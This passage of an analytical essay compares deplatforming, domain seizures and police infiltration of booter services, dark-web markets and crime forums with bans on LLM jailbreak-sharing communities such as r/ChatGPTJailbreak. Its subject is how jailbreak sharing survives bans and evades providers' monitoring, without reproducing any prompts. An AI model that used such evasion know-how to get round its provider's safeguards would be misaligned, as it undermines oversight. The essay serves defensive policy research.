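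The closest comparison in subject is MrDeepFakes, a large site for fake sexual images and videos of real people. It opened a week after Reddit banned the subreddit r/deepfakes. It shut down in May 2025, saying a service provider had dropped it. A week earlier, the US House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish such images without consent.

In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested whether the two events had reduced this activity on three other sites. They estimated what would have happened on each site without the events by combining its sections on other kinds of pornography into a composite that had previously followed the same trend as the deepfake section. Over the next 23 weeks, one site, which they do not name, had 737 more deepfake posts a week than expected and 111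 more newly active contributors. The adult-requests board on the anonymous forum 4chan had about 3,300 more posts a week than expected. The researchers read a random sample of 1,000 opening posts from that board, and 86% were requests for fake sexual images of real people.

Former MrDeepFakes users are unlikely to account for all of this rise. The site received 48,734 posts in its seven years, or about 130 a week. AI tools were also becoming better and easier to use, and a comparison with sections for ordinary pornography doesn't control well for that. On the unnamed site, the rise began in March, before the vote and the shutdown. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro have good evidence that demand survived, but much weaker evidence of how many people moved.

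### Moving out of sight

Most of these communities moved to places where researchers could still count their members, which is partly why researchers chose them. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues picked r/The_Donald and r/Incels in part because both moved to public websites. Studying them would have raised further technical and ethical problems if their members had scattered across private Telegram channels. *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (2024) notes that banned users often go to less public platforms such as Telegram, where they are harder to track. Published figures on displacement therefore come mostly from cases in which defenders lost the least visibility.

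A community can also become harder to see while staying on the same platform. CyberInsider's *Telegram's tightened moderation failed to dislodge cybercrime* summarises research by the security company Check Point, which found no meaningful migration to rival apps although Telegram removed more than 43.5 million channels and groups in 2025. Over three months, underground communities shared about 3 million invitation links to Telegram, compared with 153,000 to Discord and 8,000 to Signal. One Russian-speaking group tried SimpleX, a more private app, but returned to Telegram when its followers did not join it.

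The groups that stayed made themselves harder to watch. Many now require newcomers to ask permission to join, which keeps out software that monitors channels automatically. They also set up backup channels so members can regroup as soon as Telegram removes the main one. According to Check Point's *Telegram's Crackdown in 2026 and Why Cyber Criminals Are Still Winning*, forwarded copies of messages keep circulating after Telegram blocks the channel they came from.

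An analyst at Kaspersky, another security company, interprets the same crackdown differently and sees "the early stages of migration", because a criminal shop that keeps disappearing struggles to keep its customers. According to Security MEA's *Kaspersky Finds Telegram Crackdown Squeezes Cybercriminal Networks*, deals that require a lot of trust, such as those over unknown software flaws, still take place on forums that vet members by reputation. Check Point's link counts are firmer evidence than an analyst's impression, but they cover only links that Check Point could find, so they would miss a group that moved quietly and invited its members one by one.

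Neither company measured how much less defenders could see. Researchers could test this directly by recording how many of a set of known groups an outsider could read before the crackdown, then checking the same groups afterwards. No study of a banned community seems to have done this.

### How jailbreak sharing differs

Hate and harassment communities need an audience or a target, which limits how far they can retreat. Tamar Mitts, a political scientist at Columbia University, studied more than a hundred extremist groups and found that they organise on small, lightly moderated platforms but keep using large ones to reach the public (interviewed in Wang, 2025, *How Extremist Groups Navigate the Online Ecosystem*). VOX-Pol's *The 'Great Migration'*, which discusses far-right extremists who tried to leave Telegram, argues that a closed app is poor for propaganda but may suit private messaging.

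Propaganda needs an audience, but a jailbreak works just as well if only ten people in a chat know it. A private channel is therefore a better substitute for a jailbreak forum than for a propaganda channel. Forum users who move to one mainly lose the crowd of testers, along with any reputation they had as posters.

Post counts are also less informative for jailbreak forums than for harassment forums. If a harassment forum loses half its posts, its victims probably face less abuse, though Vu and colleagues had no data on harm offline. After the same drop on a jailbreak forum, the remaining posts may include every jailbreak that worked. Film piracy is a better comparison in this respect, since anyone with a copy can pass it on. *Binge, Bot, Repeat* (2026), a study of film and television piracy on Telegram, describes operators who spread their files over several channels and advertise backups,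 so removing one channel achieves little. Unlike pirated films, however, jailbreaks for models such as ChatGPT often stop working within weeks, so someone who loses touch with the community soon has only outdated prompts.

The loss of casual members is therefore the finding most likely to apply to r/ChatGPTJailbreak. If the subreddit behaved like the two communities that Horta Ribeiro and colleagues studied, the number of people posting would have fallen by between half and nine-tenths over four months. The actual loss may be smaller, because joining an existing Discord server takes less effort than following a community to an unfamiliar website. There should also be fewer newcomers, since people find subreddits through searches and recommendations but usually need a link to find a Discord server.

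It is harder to say what happened to people who only read, because most studies of banned communities count people who post. Vu and colleagues did estimate visits to Kiwi Farms, and found that they fell by about half, roughly in line with posts. A jailbreak forum mostly serves readers who copy jailbreaks. They might give up sooner because they have no friends there, or search harder because they want a jailbreak that works today.

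A core of users should also persist after a jailbreak forum is banned, and this matters more than it does for a harassment forum. Half the core of a harassment forum can do perhaps half the harm, but half the people who write good jailbreaks can still supply everyone they admit to a private channel, and one member who reposts a prompt elsewhere can supply many more. So whether a ban reduces the number of people with a working jailbreak depends heavily on how often jailbreaks leak from private groups. A researcher with archives of open Discord servers from 2025 and 2026 could at least count how many new jailbreaks appeared there before and after the ban, and how many former Reddit usernames came with them.

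## Do seizures reduce attacks, and for how long?

Post counts from banned communities don't show whether attacks fell, because a forum can lose most of its members without any drop in the harm they cause. To find out, researchers need a count of attacks that does not depend on what forum members write. Nobody appears to have published one for jailbreaks, but researchers have kept one since 2014 for booters, websites that sell attacks that knock other sites or connections offline.

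A booter is a paid service that floods a target with traffic. For about $20, a customer can launch unlimited ten-minute attacks for a month, each strong enough to knock a home connection or a school offline, according to Light Blue Touchpaper's *Evidence based policing (of booters)*. The customer needs no more skill than someone who copies a jailbreak. Running or using a booter is illegal in most countries, though many customers have thought it was legal.

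### The seizures of December 2022 and May 2023

On December 14, 2022, the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to 48 booters, about half of those then operating. On May 5, 2023, US authorities seized 13 more domains from 11 booters, nine of which had lost a domain in December. Police also arrested several alleged operators, and the UK's National Crime Agency (NCA) set up decoy booters to make customers distrust the market.

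Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) measured the results in *Assessing the Aftermath*. The researchers had helped the police rank their targets, so they were not independent, but their findings were not especially favorable to the operation. Police redirected the seized domains to a page that the researchers hosted, which logged visits until the end of July 2023. The researchers used estimates from the analytics company Similarweb for traffic before the seizures and for traffic to replacement sites.

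The researchers counted attacks from four sources between July 2021 and June 2023. Two were networks of honeypots, Hopscotch and AmpPot. Booters often send small requests to misconfigured machines called reflectors, which send much larger replies to the victim. A honeypot imitates a reflector and records the attempted attack without passing on the traffic. The third source was alerts from customers of the network company NETSCOUT. For the fourth, the researchers visited 207 booters every Monday to note the running totals of attacks that most of them display to attract business. They used a statistical model to estimate how many attacks to expect from each source, given the trend and the time of year, and tested whether the counts fell below that estimate in the weeks after each seizure.

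| Source | Weekly attacks before December seizures | After | Change, adjusted for trend and season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch | 45,000 | 25,000 | −39% |
| AmpPot | 80,000 | 40,000 | −43% |
| NETSCOUT, UDP attacks (the kind most linked to booters) | 100,000 | 70,000 | −16% |
| NETSCOUT, TCP attacks | 300,000 | 240,000 | −1% (not significant) |
| Booters' own totals | 55 million | 45 million | −13% |

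Vu and colleagues put the fall in attacks at 20–40%, lasting at most about six weeks. The adjusted changes, converted here from the model's coefficients, are uncertain. For Hopscotch, the plausible range is 3% to 62%. By February 2023, Hopscotch was recording more attacks than before the operation.

Even the 20–40% estimate probably overstates the effect of the seizures, because attacks often dip around Christmas. Hopscotch and NETSCOUT also recorded significant falls in December 2021, when there were no seizures, though AmpPot did not. The researchers therefore treat their estimate as an upper bound. A 20–40% fall lasting six weeks would have prevented as many attacks as booters normally launch in about one to two and a half weeks.

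The May seizures had no clear effect on attacks in any of the sources. All 11 booters returned, in a median of 42 hours. Of the 48 seized in December, 25 returned, in a median of 19 hours. Among the 23 that never returned, two operators announced that they were leaving and the rest left without saying so. Vu and colleagues suggest that seizures may drive out only the less committed operators, in which case the May operation mostly targeted people who had already shown they would rebuild.

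### Fewer visitors, as many attacks

Customers returned less readily than the sites did. Before December 2022, the domains that the FBI later seized drew 20,000 to 25,000 visits a day. Two weeks after the seizures, the replacement sites had settled at about 5,000, although most had nearly the same names. The researchers put the loss at 80–90%, but these rounded figures imply slightly less. The number of attacks still recovered within six weeks.

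The visitor logs offer a partial explanation. Of the 653,107 internet addresses that reached the researchers' page, 75% had tried only one seized domain. Someone who knows only one booter has to search for another when it disappears. A major site that listed booters had shut down after the December seizures, and search results were filling with news of arrests, so many casual customers may have given up. The other 25% had tried more than one seized domain and evidently knew where else to look.

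However, the 75% figure is weak evidence that people gave up. The logs covered only seized domains and the NCA's decoys, so a customer who went straight from a seized booter to a working one looks the same as one who quit. One person can also appear under several addresses.

A few customers can account for many attacks while adding little to a count of visitors. In March 2023, requests from automated software to one seized booter jumped to about 500 a day and stayed high for six weeks. Most came from one customer's account, whose software kept ordering three-hour attacks on a few victims, apparently without anyone noticing that the service was gone. Vu and colleagues think the customer was probably a reseller.

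Two large booters, which by their own figures carried out more than half of all attacks, also survived both operations. They grew no faster than before, and the recovery came from small new booters.

Banning a jailbreak forum could likewise drive away most readers but do little to reduce harm if a few determined people cause most of it. Fake bikini pictures differ because each casual user can pick a new victim, so losing casual users should spare some people even if the experts continue.

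### Hack Forums closes its booter section

The closest precedent for closing a jailbreak forum is from October 28, 2016. After an FBI agent phoned its owner, Hack Forums, then the largest hacking forum, removed the section where booters advertised and banned their adverts from the rest of the site. Nobody seized a booter that day, so any effect on attacks should have come from the loss of the meeting place.

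Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *Booting the Booters*, found that attacks recorded by honeypots ran 30% below the expected level for 13 weeks after the closure. Attacks fell 48% for targets in the UK and 52% for those in France, both for 15 weeks, and 30% for targets in the United States, for seven weeks. Poland saw no change. The researchers think the closure made working booters harder to find and took away a place where customers compared services and exchanged tips. Jailbreak forums similarly help readers find working jailbreaks, compare them and exchange tips.

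If the closure caused the whole fall, it prevented about four weeks' worth of attacks, more than the seizure of 49 domains did in 2022. But its effect is hard to isolate. The researchers looked for periods when attacks fell below what their model predicted and matched each to a known event, which is a weaker test than predicting a fall in advance. Police had arrested two alleged booter operators three weeks before the closure. In early December, while attacks were still low, police in 13 countries arrested 34 people and cautioned 101 suspects in an operation against customers. These arrests may have caused some of the 30% fall.

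The effect did not last either. From early 2017, attacks grew steadily for almost two years, although the trade never regained a central forum. One replacement attracted nearly 800 members before it closed in April 2018, and later attempts failed. According to *Influence, infrastructure, and recentering cybercrime policing* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2021), many small Discord and Telegram channels, each devoted to one booter, took the forum's place. An FBI agent interviewed for the paper counted the dispersal as a success.

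After the dispersal, researchers could still examine 236 channels containing about 1.8 million messages. Booter operators advertise their channels and leave them open because they want customers. People who share jailbreaks for free don't have that reason to let strangers in, so the same dispersal could hide far more from defenders.

### A dispute over the 2018 seizures

In December 2018 the FBI seized 15 booter domains and announced three arrests. Collier and colleagues found that attacks were 32% below the expected level for ten weeks. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Wichtlhuber and colleagues, 2019) studied the same operation using traffic from a large internet exchange and two internet providers, and found no significant relief for victims.

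Kopp and colleagues did find a sharp fall in traffic to reflectors. For one type of attack, the daily average at the exchange dropped to less than a third of its previous level. But traffic from reflectors to victims did not fall significantly, and neither did the number of systems under attack. They conclude that seizing a booter's website is not enough while the reflectors stay online for others to use.

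The two studies may disagree partly because they measured different things. Honeypots record requests sent to reflectors, and Kopp and colleagues also saw a fall there. But their count of victims included only floods above one gigabit per second, which about 9% of targets reached, so it would have missed a drop in smaller attacks. They also compared the weeks before and after the seizure without adjusting for the season. The same problem could affect measurements of jailbreaks, since a fall in attempts at one stage may not mean that fewer people are harmed.

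### Warning people before they start

The cheapest measure in these studies, at a few thousand pounds, was an advertising campaign that shut down no booters. From late December 2017 to June 2018, the NCA bought Google search adverts telling people in the UK aged 16 to 24 who were looking for booters that denial-of-service attacks were illegal.

Attacks on UK targets rose throughout 2017, levelled off during the advertising campaign, and began to climb again a few months after the adverts stopped. Attacks on US targets rose faster during the campaign than before it. A British court sentenced a man over another booter just before the campaign, which may have contributed to this levelling off, but the researchers could link that case to only three weeks of lower UK attacks. The comparison rests on one campaign in one country. Vu and colleagues note that similar adverts elsewhere in Europe had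 mixed, short-term effects.

Collier and colleagues think the adverts worked because many newcomers believed booters were legal and few people took pride in using one. Even members of booter channels mocked booters as something for children. Jailbreaking carries more prestige and is often legal, so the same message would be less effective and sometimes untrue. An advert could still truthfully warn that a provider may ban the user's account, or that publishing fake sexual images of real people is a crime in the United States.

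### When an illegal market disappears

Dark-web markets, which sell drugs, stolen cards and other illegal goods through anonymous websites, recover even faster than booters. ElBahrawy, Alessandretti and colleagues (2019), in *Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces*, used 133 million Bitcoin transactions to study the effects of 24 market closures. Total trade across the markets dipped after each closure and recovered in nine days on average, with a median of three.

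The people who moved had been much more active than those who did not. They traded a median total of $3,883 in Bitcoin across the data, compared with $387 for the others. The same selection effect appears in banned communities. Five days after a closure, about 85% of the regular users who would normally be expected to return were trading on another market.

When a drug market closed, an average of 66% of the users who moved in the first week went to the same market, usually one that was already large or shared many users with the closed one. Booter customers found no common destination after Hack Forums closed its booter section. One likely reason is that rival drug markets were already open and seeking customers, whereas every new central forum for booters failed. Jailbreakers could gather on an existing Discord server, but if Discord removed large servers as they formed, the community might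 scatter as the booter trade did.

The study offers limited evidence about police action because only nine of the 24 closures were raids. In twelve others, the administrators shut the market and took their customers' money, and the remaining three markets closed voluntarily. Customers who have been robbed may behave differently from those who fear arrest, although in the study people chose their next market in much the same way whatever the reason for the closure. Police can also exploit the rush to a new market, as Dutch police did when they secretly ran one called Hansa.

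### Seizures since 2025

Evidence on more recent operations is thinner. In May 2025, Microsoft and several police forces seized about 2,300 domains behind Lumma Stealer, a program that criminals rent to steal passwords and other data. Microsoft wrote in *Disrupting Lumma Stealer* (2025) that the seizure was meant to slow attacks, make them less effective, cut criminals' income and gather intelligence.

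The seizure seems to have reduced Lumma's attacks only briefly. *Back to Business*, by the security company Trend Micro, reports that the number of its customers' accounts targeted by Lumma dipped slightly in May and returned to usual levels in June and July. This covers only one company's customers, and Trend Micro sells protection against such threats. The figures also don't show whether Lumma's income recovered.

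The effect on visibility may have lasted longer. According to Trend Micro, Lumma's operators moved away from public crime forums to more covert channels and relied less on Cloudflare, a US company, and more on Russian hosting. Check Point found that some forum users had expected Lumma to stop advertising, spread by word of mouth and vet its customers. Defenders could still detect the program on infected computers, but a jailbreak leaves traces only in the provider's traffic, so an outside security company would have no equivalent way to detect it.

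Police have also continued to seize booters. In April 2026 they took 53 domains, arrested four people and obtained databases with more than three million user accounts (Paganini, 2026, *Operation PowerOFF*). The services had more than 75,000 users, and police began warning those they could identify. The U.S. Department of Justice's (2026) seizure banner also reminds visitors that such attacks are illegal. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how many attacks the operation prevented, although data from the honeypots could provide one. Police still found 53 domains worth seizing more than three years after the December 2022 operation, which suggests that the trade is still healthy.

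### How far jailbreaks resemble booters

A booter is a small business with several weak points. In *Stress Testing the Booters*, Karami, Park and McCoy (2015) found that booters depend on advertising, attack servers, hosting and payment. Payment has proved especially vulnerable. According to research cited by Collier and colleagues, only 11% of PayPal customers at vDOS, a large booter, switched to Bitcoin after PayPal closed accounts linked to booters. Even so, vDOS probably stayed profitable.

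Booters also depend on the few people willing to do the dull work of keeping servers running. Many small booters resell attacks from larger ones, and one operator told Collier and colleagues that 70% of the service's power came from other sites. After the 2018 seizures, some server managers quit, including one who said the risk no longer justified the tedium, and services that relied on them failed too.

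A jailbreak has none of these weak points, and even booters recover in weeks, so closing a jailbreak forum might achieve less. But a booter's operator can replace a seized domain in hours, whereas someone has to find a new jailbreak each time the provider blocks the old one. Forum members report that providers usually block a jailbreak within a week.

Closing a jailbreak forum should therefore take effect later than seizing a booter. A seizure stops attacks at once, and the effect fades as customers find another booter. When a forum closes, readers still have their saved prompts, so little should change until those prompts fail. The loss then lasts until the reader finds a new source. A six-week delay barely matters to someone who can then buy another booter subscription, but several generations of jailbreaks could appear and stop working in that time. Readers who already belong to a Discord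 server would notice no gap, and neither would people who use open-weight models.

The comparison with booters works much better for paid jailbreaking services such as Kriminal. These services need a website, a way to take payments, accounts with an AI provider, and someone to replace the hidden jailbreak whenever it fails. Police can seize such a service much as they seize a booter, but they should expect it to come back. *How to Disrupt a Market* (2026), an economic study of illegal markets, lists sites that re-form under new names among the main limits of seizures.

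AI companies could test this with the method used for booters. For example, OpenAI could count how many accounts used a known jailbreak each week before and after Reddit banned r/ChatGPTJailbreak, and compare the result with the expected trend. It would have to use the same detector for the whole period, because a better filter introduced halfway through would look like a rise in attacks. It would also need data from earlier years to account for seasonal changes, since Reddit, like the FBI, acted in December.

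## What is gained by infiltrating a forum instead of closing it?

Closing a forum ends both the harm that members do there and the flow of information about it, while infiltration lets both continue. Police and intelligence agencies have faced this choice for about two decades, mostly over forums used by terrorists, card thieves and drug dealers.

### A jihadist website run by spies

In 2008, the CIA, the National Security Agency, the Defense Department and others debated what to do about a jihadist website that the CIA and the Saudi government had reportedly set up as a trap. According to *Terrorist Use of the Internet*, a 2011 Congressional Research Service report for the US Congress, analysts used the site to follow militants' plans, which led to arrests before the attacks could take place. But militants entering Iraq were reportedly also using it to pass on plans for attacks on American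 troops. The danger to the troops was judged to outweigh the value of the intelligence, and a military team dismantled the site, accidentally disrupting servers in Saudi Arabia, Germany and Texas.

The intelligence and the danger came from the same conversations, so the agencies could not keep one without the other. The public account doesn't estimate how many attacks the site helped to plan or prevent, so it is hard to say who was right. The Congressional Research Service also notes that people can easily move a dismantled site to another server, in which case the agencies would have lost their view of it and gained very little. The argument continues. The defence reporter Mark Pomerleau said "There's always a desire to not disrupt [intelligence] collection" in a podcast interview that Kauffman summarises in *Splitting commands, balancing missions*.

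A provider that watches a jailbreak forum has an easier choice, because it can block the jailbreaks it finds there and leave the forum open. It cannot block jailbreaks that work on open-weight models.

Jihadica's *Spy Forums* guesses that the site was al-Hesbah, a forum popular with Saudi activists, and argues that it doesn't matter who runs a forum as long as the participants think it is real. They may keep using it even when they have doubts. A reader's comment under the post cites a March 2006 article on another Islamist site that already accused intelligence services of operating on al-Hesbah. If the guess is right, the forum stayed open for more than two years after that accusation.

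### DarkMarket and Hansa

Police have run criminal sites too. DarkMarket was an English-language forum for trading stolen card details. An FBI agent posing as a spammer joined it, won its administrators' trust and took over its servers in 2006, which let the FBI monitor members' messages and connections. A rival criminal soon found and published evidence that the spammer was working with the police, but many members dismissed it as a smear. When the operation ended in October 2008, the FBI announced 56 arrests and $70 million in prevented losses. The $70 million is the FBI's own estimate, and a full account would subtract what members stole with the forum's help during those two years.

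Dutch police ran a much shorter operation, operating the dark-web drug market Hansa for 27 days in 2017. *Lost in the Dream* (van Wegberg and Verburgh, 2018) describes how a tip about the location of Hansa's server led to a year-long investigation, the arrest of its administrators in Germany and a police-controlled copy of its servers in Lithuania. Police turned off the encryption of private messages so they could read the street addresses sent through the site.

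On July 5, nearly halfway through the Dutch police's time running Hansa, the FBI took down AlphaBay, a far larger market, and kept quiet about it. Many of AlphaBay's users assumed that the administrators had run off with their money. Bradley and Stringhini (2019), in *A Qualitative Evaluation of Two Different Law Enforcement Approaches*, studied what people wrote about these events in two subreddits about dark-web markets. The posters recommended Hansa more than any other replacement because they liked its payment system and thought it safe. So many people tried to join that Hansa had to suspend new registrations for a time. The Dutch police closed it on July 20 and announced that they had been running it.

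People bought and sold drugs on Hansa for almost four weeks while the police controlled it, and some Reddit users called this hypocritical. But control also let the police reduce some of the harm by banning the sale of fentanyl, an opioid that kills in tiny doses, on July 18. Some users welcomed the ban because they thought it made a police raid less likely.

### What the drug dealers did next

Van Wegberg and Verburgh tried to find out where sellers went by looking at Dream Market, which became the largest market after the two closures. They searched other markets for the usernames and encryption keys of all 220 sellers who registered on Dream Market's forum in July and August 2017. Anyone can copy a username, but only the holder of a key can sign messages with it, so buyers use the key to recognise a seller they trust.

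Half of the new sellers came from AlphaBay alone, 8% had traded on both AlphaBay and Hansa, and only 2% came from Hansa alone. The other 40% had no traceable history. Of the 131 sellers with a history, two-thirds kept both their name and their key. The number of new sellers from AlphaBay rose steeply after that market closed, while the number without a history began to climb around July 22, just after the Dutch announcement.

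Van Wegberg and Verburgh suggest that many of these apparent newcomers were Hansa sellers who had abandoned their names, keys and reputations because they thought the police had them. The timing fits, and a few sellers had evidently tried to change identity and failed, for instance by registering a new key with an old email address. A seller who starts again has to win customers from nothing, so this would be a real setback that an ordinary closure does not cause. When the drug market Archetyp went offline in June 2025, sellers were back on forums within hours, according to Global Initiative's *An archetypal drug market*. They proved who they were with signed messages that linked their new accounts to their old ones.

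The 2017 numbers have other explanations, though. Hansa was a small market before AlphaBay's users arrived, so few sellers could have come from it whatever the police did. Some of the sellers without a history may have been new, drawn in by the publicity. The study doesn't count brand-new sellers in an ordinary month, which would help show how many of these were new, and it covers only about six weeks after Hansa closed.

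Reddit comments point to a weaker effect. Before anyone knew that police were involved, 132 comments discussed whether to keep trading after AlphaBay's closure, and nine of their writers (7%) planned to leave or take a break. After the police announcements, the share who were put off rose to about 15%, and the rest of those who stated a plan still meant to continue. Some of them said they would make only small purchases directly from sellers they already trusted. People's worries changed more than their plans did. The share of contributors who reported losing money fell from over 60% to 13%, while many more worried about what the police now knew.

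Users also became suspicious of replacement markets. Since Hansa had been the most recommended market after AlphaBay, some reasoned that the most recommended market after Hansa must be a trap too. Bradley and Stringhini found that this made it hard for users to agree on a replacement. Even so, Dream Market went from about 20 new users a day to more than 60.

Collecting names does not frighten people much by itself. In an earlier operation called Hyperion, police in several countries wrote to, phoned or visited people they suspected of using drug markets. The Swedish police alone said they had spoken to 3,000. Reddit users hardly reacted, though the comparison is a little unfair to Hyperion because discussion of letters to individuals is harder to find in a forum archive than discussion of a famous market. Many of those contacted said the police were relying on purchases from before 2014,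 so users evidently notice when the police wait years to use what they have learned. Others took the warnings as a sign that the police could not make arrests.

### Decoy booters

The UK's National Crime Agency used a cheaper method against booters. It set up several websites that looked like working booters but could not attack anything, and revealed this in March 2023, after several thousand people had visited them. Anyone who registered gave their details to investigators, who planned to contact users in the UK and send the details of users abroad to police in their countries.

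A decoy avoids the main moral problem with Hansa because no one is harmed while it runs, but it yields much less information. Investigators learn who wanted to buy an attack, but nothing about how real booters work or who runs them. The agency's larger aim was to make customers wonder whether the next booter was real, which is why it announced the operation and did not say how many decoys remained. It is unclear how well this worked, because the decoys ran during the same months as the domain seizures and either could explain changes in the attack counts.

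Police or a provider could set up a decoy jailbreaking service in the same way. The case for it is weaker, because asking for a jailbreak usually isn't a crime. Customers of these services also already risk being scammed, so one more reason for doubt might not change their behavior much.

### XSS

French police began investigating XSS, a Russian-language crime forum with more than 50,000 members by Europol's count, in July 2021. They intercepted messages on a chat server that members used. On July 22, 2025, Ukrainian and French officers arrested the forum's suspected administrator in Kyiv, and police took over its main web address, according to The Hacker News' *Europol Arrests XSS Forum Admin in Kyiv* (2025). XSS remained open to people who traded stolen data and hacking tools during the four years it took to gather this evidence.

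XSS was back at a new address within days, but its members were uneasy because they could not tell whether the police were now running it. Krebs on Security (2025) described an "ongoing frenzy of speculation and panic" about who the arrested man was. Former moderators opened a rival called DamageLib, a name that recalls XSS's early name, DaMaGeLaB. Others went to Exploit, an established forum and longtime competitor of XSS.

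A signed message could not settle the matter for members of XSS as it had for Archetyp's sellers. Such a message can show that a seller still holds an old key, but XSS members were worried about the forum's owner, and the police might have had the owner's keys and servers. Registrations on DamageLib would be weak evidence of how many people moved there, because accounts are free and investigators and journalists also sign up.

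Members who had seen earlier operations became suspicious on their own, so the police got some of the effect of the Hansa operation without having to run a criminal forum after the arrest. It is hard to know whether the police planned for this suspicion.

### Trust and where people move

The choice between DamageLib and Exploit was largely about trust. In a short position paper, *Where is Dmitry going*, Allodi, Ricaldi and colleagues (2024) ask why a criminal joins one forum and not another. They start from earlier work that compared more than 20 forums on 28 features meant to protect buyers and sellers. The forums that attracted sellers of the most damaging tools tended to vet sellers or keep some members apart from others, and their administrators did not trade there themselves. The forums those sellers avoided had different features.

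The researchers then looked for the same protections in 543 Telegram groups and channels, most of them Russian-speaking. They found few, such as members vouching for each other, and groups rarely advertised even those. The researchers suspect that a stranger who finds such a group by following links can mostly buy cheap goods such as stolen data. But many sellers build a reputation on a forum and then deal with customers on Telegram. In a sample of 500 adverts that linked to Telegram, taken from six forums including XSS, the link was most often meant for starting a private conversation with the seller. These results are preliminary, and much of the counting relied on keywords.

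By this reasoning, a new forum run by known moderators has an advantage over an anonymous chat group, and an old forum with a working reputation system has a larger one. More people can move and still trust one another when they can take more of their reputation with them.

Using a jailbreak from a forum takes less trust than buying stolen card numbers. A card buyer has to pay before finding out whether the numbers work, while a forum reader can test a prompt within a minute and risks only an account. Readers therefore have little reason to care who wrote a jailbreak. The person sharing it does need to trust the readers, because a single reader who works for the provider can get it blocked for everyone. Vetting in a private jailbreak group would mostly keep out observers, and an honest but careless member could be as dangerous to the group as a spy.

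### Watching jailbreakers

Researchers such as Shen and colleagues have collected jailbreaks from open Discord servers without much difficulty. Software can collect posts on a large scale even from sites that require a login. For *Characterizing Activity on the Deep and Dark Web* (2019), Tavabi, Bartley and colleagues used programs that logged in to more than 250 forums, most of them about hacking or fraud, and copied the posts.

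Such copying also preserves the record if the forum closes. Reddit banned both of the subreddits that Bradley and Stringhini studied in March 2018, before their paper appeared. Their study was possible only because a Reddit user had been archiving the whole site. Even that archive had gaps, since 38% of the posts it held from the larger subreddit had already been deleted. Anyone who wants to study a jailbreak forum should therefore copy it while it is open, but doing this with software may break the platform's terms. Reddit cited Rule 8 when it banned r/ChatGPTJailbreak, and its clarification of that rule is largely about unauthorised scraping. A researcher who had copied that subreddit with software might have broken the rule more plainly than its members did.

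Software is less useful once a group asks newcomers to apply, because a person then has to join, probably under a false name, and may have to deceive the people who decide on admission. On an open forum, researchers can reasonably argue that members expected strangers to read their posts, and that asking thousands of people for consent is impractical. This argument is much weaker for an invitation-only chat, where members will often have shared personal details unrelated to jailbreaks. An observer can limit the intrusion by keeping only the text of the jailbreaks and their dates. A university ethics board might accept that, though it would want to know why the researchers could not answer the same question from a public source.

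A vetted group may also expect something in return for admission, such as a working jailbreak. An academic who writes a new one to get in makes the problem worse. Offering one would do little harm if the provider had already agreed to block it within a day or two, but the group may notice how quickly it stopped working. Watching in silence is ethically safer, although members may remove people who never post.

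The law also treats observers differently depending on who they are. A provider's employee or an academic mainly risks breaking a platform's terms, or privacy law if they keep personal data. Government agents face tighter limits. The Congressional Research Service explains that US agencies have to establish whether Americans may be taking part in a forum, because the Constitution protects their speech and privacy. A jailbreak server will usually include some Americans, and much of what they post is probably legal. Police would find it easier to justify an operation against people who sell fake nude pictures or illicit access to AI services than one against hobbyists. Even for Hansa, where the trade was plainly criminal, van Wegberg, Verburgh and colleagues left the question of legality to the courts in *Examining the Effects of Operation Bayonet on Dream Market*.

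An observer should also decide in advance what would justify breaking cover. If a member of a private group gets real help towards a weapon, the observer faces the same problem as the agencies did in 2008, with less time to decide. *How to Disrupt a Market* makes the more general point that weakening an illegal market while leaving it open may do more good overall than closing it, but may also implicitly allow crimes to continue.

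### Using the information without losing it

Information from a private group is useful only if the provider acts on it, and acting on it can expose the observer. If jailbreaks keep failing a day after someone posts them, members will conclude that one of them is talking to the provider.

Suppose 200 people in a private server share a jailbreak that the provider would take 30 days to find without an observer there. Two hundred people using it for 30 days makes 6,000 person-days of use. If an observer reports the jailbreak at once and the provider blocks it on the third day, the total falls to 600. If the provider waits until the tenth day to avoid exposing the observer, the total is 2,000, which is still a third of what it would have been. The provider can therefore accept the delay for a jailbreak that people use for erotic stories, but not for one that gives dangerous answers about weapons.

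Providers can hide their infiltration more easily than the police could. Members of crime forums already expect a jailbreak to fail within about a week, and they know that providers search their own traffic, so they may well blame a classifier when the real cause was an informer. A provider could also use the informer's tip only to find matching conversations in its traffic, then train its filter on those conversations.

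If members discover an observer, they are likely to become more careful, and the next observer will find it harder to get in. After the police operation against Hansa, Reddit users advised one another to encrypt their own messages, take a break from trading and switch to a currency harder to trace than Bitcoin. They also wanted future markets to drop automatic encryption, because it had made people lazy and the police had exploited this. Jailbreakers could respond by moving to smaller groups, where outsiders could no longer observe them.

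Users of a disrupted forum sometimes move somewhere no harder to watch. In 2013, attacks of unknown origin disrupted three jihadist forums that US intelligence was monitoring closely, and The Washington Times (2013) reported that many users were shifting to Twitter, which was at least as easy to watch. But jailbreakers, unlike propagandists, don't need an audience, so the drug buyers are probably a better guide to how they would react.

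### Does distrust slow learning?

Distrust could in principle have some of the effects of a closure while leaving a forum open to defenders. The best controlled evidence is the experiment in *How to Disrupt a Market*. It put 392 people into small artificial markets, each with three sellers and four buyers, for 20 rounds. Sellers could lie about the quality of their goods, and buyers rated them after each purchase. In some markets, the researchers replaced a fifth of the ratings with random ones. In others, a fifth of the purchases never arrived, and the buyer did not know why.

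False ratings made no difference to how well the market worked. Buyers had found sellers they liked and relied on their own experience. Failed deliveries reduced the market's efficiency, meaning the share of the possible gains from trade that people achieved, by 70%. Some of that loss was the missing goods, but buyers also bought 18% fewer goods. The largest seller's share of business rose from 41% to 59%, because a seller with two sales in a round seldom had both deliveries fail and could keep a decent reputation.

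For jailbreaks, this suggests that an infiltrator who posts fake votes or false complaints would achieve little, since readers can test a prompt themselves. A jailbreak that has stopped working by the time a reader tries it is the equivalent of a failed delivery. Providers can cause such failures by blocking jailbreaks quickly, without infiltrating anything. If jailbreaks fail often enough, readers may give up on forums or turn to the few posters whose prompts usually work, who would be easier to watch than a large crowd. However, the participants were paid volunteers trading imaginary goods, and a reader loses much less from a failed jailbreak than a buyer does from a failed purchase.

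Criminals also find ways to repair trust. The security company Trend Micro found widespread fear of police monitoring on dark-web markets. Infosecurity Magazine's *Police Efforts Help to Erode Trust on Dark Web* reported that someone then created a site called DarkNet Trust to verify sellers.

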